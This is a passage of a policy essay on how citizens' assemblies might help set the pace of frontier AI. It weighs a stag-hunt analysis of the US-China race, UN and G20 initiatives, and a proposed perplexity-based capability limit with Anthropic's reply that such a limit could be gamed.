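The companies reply that they never meant these exercises to replace government. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* quotes OpenAI's description of them as "complements rather than substitutes" for regulation, and reports that Meta sees its own forums the same way. This reply has some merit. It is sensible to ask people about things the sponsor can change, and a company can change a notification within weeks but can't control how fast its rivals move. A panel paid for by one firm would also have no right to decide for an entire industry.

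But a company controls when it releases its own models and what evidence of safety it requires first, and it could put those questions to a representative sample now. The reply also depends on some public body asking the larger questions. Of these polls, only the one on Colorado's law came close to them, and its subject excluded frontier generative systems. Even the Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the agents forum and worked with Anthropic on the public constitution, holds that labs alone shouldn't decide how such systems evolve. A deliberation on the pace of development would need a sponsor with authority over more than one company, or several companies willing to make a joint binding commitment.

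## Proposals to let citizens help set the pace of frontier AI

A panel that one company pays for can't decide how fast its competitors should move. In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly that would be independent of every AI company and every national government. Landemore is the political theorist whose *Democratic Reason* argued that diverse groups decide well, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already recommended random selection for AI. The newer essay adds an explanation of why the race continues even though the people leading it say it is too fast:

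1. AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, would each do better in a shared slowdown than in a race.
2. They race because each fears that the others will not hold back.
3. Verification, and a witness whom every side believes, would remove that fear.
4. Evaluators whom the companies engage, applying limits the companies wrote, can't be that witness.
5. A global citizens' assembly could be.

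The argument covers two races, one among companies and one between countries. Landemore and Tang observe that "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument American companies and officials use against binding rules. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would therefore also take that argument away from the companies.

### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. In AI, the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

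Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each party, racing alone is worth 6, and holding back while another party races is worth 0. If a party has one partner and believes that partner will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 6 from racing. It should hold back if p is above 60%.

More partners make this harder. With five, all of whom must hold back, the condition is

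10 × p⁵ > 6

so p has to exceed about 90% for each partner. A group can thus fail to slow down even though every member wants to and thinks each of the others is 85% likely to cooperate.

The 90% figure is based on the assumptions that the partners decide independently and that a single defector would make the slowdown fail. If the slowdown could survive one defector, perhaps a company far behind the frontier, about 73% trust in each partner would be enough. The figure also depends on racing being worth 6 whatever the others do. If a race between two parties is worth only 3 to each, because it is so dangerous, the threshold with one partner falls from 60% to 43%.

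Verification can help even when it makes nobody more trustworthy. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the others to start racing again and end up with 4 instead of 0. With one partner, holding back is then the better choice when

10p + 4(1 − p) > 6

which requires only 33% trust. With five partners the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. This benefit depends on speed, because an inspector who discovers the cheating a year late has mostly confirmed who won.

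### When racing pays anyway

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend on how much a lead is worth.

| One party's choice | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: race | 6 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
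| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 12 | 3 |

Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires a penalty for racing as well as a credible witness, because a government that is certain its rival is holding back still gains 2 by racing. With these numbers, a penalty between 2 and 3 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and a larger one makes holding back the best choice whatever the other side does. Governments that deal with each other for decades can also punish cheating later, but that threat is weak if the winner of the race gains a permanent advantage.

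Whether the governments are in a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose a lead is worth 20 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 70% values the lead at 6, as in the stag hunt. One that puts it at 30% values the lead at 14 and would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Landemore and Tang's first premise therefore holds only if leaders in both capitals already take the danger seriously, since one government that doesn't is enough to break a slowdown.

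Scholars disagree about whether restraint in AI development serves the interests of both the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because neither country can dominate the other if both obtain transformative AI at about the same time. But an article on China-US Focus describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which the American shift from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas" serves the national interest at other countries' expense.

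What leaders say is poor evidence on this question. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise to cooperate is weak evidence of the speaker's intentions if the speaker would benefit from the listener's cooperation either way. Altman's quick agreement with Amodei is consistent with wanting to slow down, but also with wanting only rivals to do so. Refusing to slow down unilaterally is equally uninformative, because it makes sense in both games. Better evidence would be what a party does once it is confident that the others have stopped.

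Biological weapons come close to being such a case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but it may have been a stag hunt in which the Soviet Union didn't trust the other countries to cooperate. The treaty had no inspections, and Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying.

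In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated when and how to announce this, but not whether each would comply, since each already thought the restraint was in its own interest. Slowing down frontier AI would require both countries to give something up, so it would need much more trust.

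### What an assembly could witness

Ordinary people in an assembly can't inspect a data centre or tell from test results whether a company has kept its promises. A slowdown in AI would need trained inspectors like those the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. So the third premise supports specialist inspectors whom both sides accept, and the case for an assembly needs a further argument. The best one is that somebody has to decide what the inspectors look for and how much progress is too much. If an assembly set that standard, at least neither side would have to accept one written by its rival.

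Landemore answered several likely objections in an essay of August 2026 about a related plan, a global "constitution" for AI. In Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the process has three stages:

1. AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. Models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
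3. Citizens' assemblies meet in every country, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for AI's benefits, and replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would also be unelected. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. Of these three criteria, a lottery best meets the first. It is weakest on accountability, because the members never face the voters.

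Landemore concedes that a constitution built on unrepresentative input would have limited legitimacy, but notes that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that people later corrected them rather than discarding them. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because those constitutions took effect through state adoption and enforcement, and women often waited more than a century for the correction. Landemore's better answer is to ask governments and the United Nations for official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results.

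Landemore would prefer several years of in-person discussion but fears there may not be enough time. The quick first stage is technically feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of governing AI through citizens chosen by lottery, says that panels can reconvene quickly. A standing assembly could meet at short notice, but its members would still need time to understand what had changed.

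The quick stage also conflicts with the reason for having a witness. Landemore and Tang reject evaluators who depend on the AI companies, yet the August plan would begin on those companies' platforms and use their models to summarise the answers. Landemore recognises much of the problem. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in a survey of 88 countries, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than any society in the world. Having several models check one another would expose some distortions, but a few companies would still control all the models, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust a standard drafted by ChatGPT.

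*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that giving an assembly the details of a technical incident could itself create risks. An assembly can set standards without many of those details. But to act as a witness, it would have to announce whether each side was complying, and members who could not see the evidence would only be repeating what the inspectors told them. Governments might let security-cleared inspectors from both sides see the evidence and report a simple yes or no. How well this worked would depend on trust in the inspectors, whether or not an assembly was involved.

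*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that random selection "shields against capture". It does make the people selected hard to bribe or cultivate in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Lobbyists would instead target the people who choose the experts and write the briefings. With the pace of a trillion-dollar industry at stake, they would have a strong incentive to do so, as would intelligence services. To guard against this, the organisers could publish all the evidence and let opponents check it, as organisers of deliberative polls already do.

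Participants would also need protection from their own governments. If an assembly's 100 seats were allocated by population, about 17 would go to people in China, who could not safely tell the world that their government was cheating. About four would go to people in the United States, and Americans who disliked the result would object that their country had so few.

Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. Countries that refused to take part would risk losing diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. Landemore admits that many governments violate the declaration daily, but thinks a weak norm is better than none.

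In a stag hunt, a weak norm might be enough, because it gives parties that already want to cooperate something to agree on. In a prisoner's dilemma, the penalties have to exceed the gain from racing. Losing access to chips could be a large enough penalty, but the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so the threat would work far better against China than against the United States. The declaration also took decades to gain its influence, and Landemore wants to hurry because AI may not leave that much time.

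The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on temporary, randomly chosen assemblies, and recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Once an assembly has dissolved, it can't strike like a union or campaign like a party if its recommendations are ignored, so somebody else would have to fight for them.

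Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much sign that it would obey a global assembly. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes how the Trump administration attacked other countries and international organisations that sought to coordinate AI policy. The paper also gives a little reason for hope, because the administration narrowed its work on AI standards to cybersecurity and alignment, where it recognised that catastrophic harm could threaten national security. China has been friendlier to international bodies, and proposed a new one for AI in July 2025, but it wants governments to run them.

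An assembly might instead influence the American government through voters. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place, and a respected assembly could give these people something specific to demand. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to replace their leaders. Public pressure could therefore slow the United States in the AI race but not China, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear.

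### Through the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and governments, companies and campaigners met for it in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, covers only non-military uses of AI, and can't make binding decisions. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give ordinary people a part in such talks, through community assemblies and global deliberation. Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel during the Bletchley summit, is the campaign's interim secretariat. In September 2026 the campaign held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

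Linking citizens to an existing forum gives them a regular audience, as the Danish panels had. But the Dialogue has no power over how fast anyone builds AI, whereas the Danish panels advised a parliament that could pass laws.

In 2024, Connected by Data helped to produce a report comparing five ways of organising global deliberation. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) summarises the comparison. The last column below gives an assessment of how well each way would suit deliberation on the pace of frontier AI.

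| Design | How it works | For the question of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Citizens examine the results of AI summits and scientific reports | Has an audience, but somebody else sets the agenda |
| Independent global assembly | Citizens write consensus reports, and a "cultural wave" spreads their ideas | Free to ask about a slowdown, but nobody has to answer |
| Distributed dialogue | Local partners hold discussions within a common framework, and a global report combines them | Reaches many places, but is slow to produce one standard |
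| Collective intelligence | Digital platforms recruit large numbers of people | Fast, but misses people who are offline |
| Commissioning body | A group of experts pays other assemblies to discuss AI | Cheap, but suits narrow topics better |

Landemore and Tang's assembly is closest to the second design, while the August plan starts with something like the fourth. The fifth would use assemblies created for other purposes. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global citizens' assembly, initially on climate change. Teaching an existing assembly about AI would probably take less time than founding a new one.

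Some campaigners want the public to do much more than advise. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly, along with a public share of AI's profits and public governing stakes in powerful AI companies. These stakes would solve the problem of enforcement, since the public could give the companies orders as an owner. But governments would have to confront the world's richest companies before the assembly could slow AI development.

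### The Manchester Compact

Britain is working through governments alone. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

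Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will pursue this agreement before introducing its own AI law, although some in Parliament want stronger rules at home.

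A stag hunt requires disclosure and independent checks, which would be useful even if the governments never agreed on a speed. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both. An honest broker can help two governments that want a deal but don't trust each other, but it has little to offer if one of them would rather win.

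The compact's four subjects do not include a role for citizens, but Britain could still consult its own citizens before the negotiations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom. The report came from a one-day event whose 99 participants were largely from government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society, so the recommendation came mostly from stakeholders rather than a cross-section of the public. A national assembly would have a clear recipient for its advice and could be ready much sooner than a global one, but could speak only for people in Britain.

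### Limits on capability

On the day Burnham spoke, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed a different way to control the pace. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring AI's ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

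A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a figure that no model may go below without proof of safeguards.

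Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. That training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

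The amount of computing used in training isn't an obvious replacement. Kaplan reports that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress, and that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders can't estimate a company's training from a distance, they will need access to verify any limit. An advantage of perplexity is that an evaluator with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it and get the same answer as the company. For a slowdown among rivals, a crude number that everyone can check might be more useful than a subtle assessment that each side disputes, provided the number isn't so easy to game that it's meaningless.

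Whether perplexity tracks dangerous abilities is a technical question, and a citizens' assembly would have nothing useful to add to Kaplan's criticism. But even a perfect measure would not say where to put the limit. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suits this case well, because it assigns tasks according to the kind of judgement they need. It would have assemblies state values and acceptable risks beforehand and review afterwards whether institutions kept to them. Specialists would diagnose incidents, and officials would handle emergencies within bounds that citizens had helped to set. Applied to capability limits, the division looks like this:

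| Question | Who should judge |
|---|---|
| Does the measure track dangerous abilities, and can companies game it? | Specialists |
| How likely are the safeguards to fail? | Specialists independent of the company |
| How strong must the evidence be before a company passes a limit? | Citizens, after hearing specialists disagree |
| Which benefits would justify going further beyond human ability? | Citizens |
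| A model has passed a limit unexpectedly. What now? | Officials, following rules that citizens helped to set |
| Did everyone follow the rules? | Specialists on the facts, citizens on whether the conduct was acceptable |

Choosing what to measure is partly a value judgment, since leaving out a model's skill at manipulating people implies that manipulation is unimportant. Citizens should therefore be able to ask what a measure leaves out. They could then answer questions that measurement can't settle. For example, specialists might estimate that a model's safeguards have a 2% chance of failing, and that six more months of work would reduce it to 1%. An assembly could say whether that reduction is worth a six-month delay in any medicines the model might help discover.
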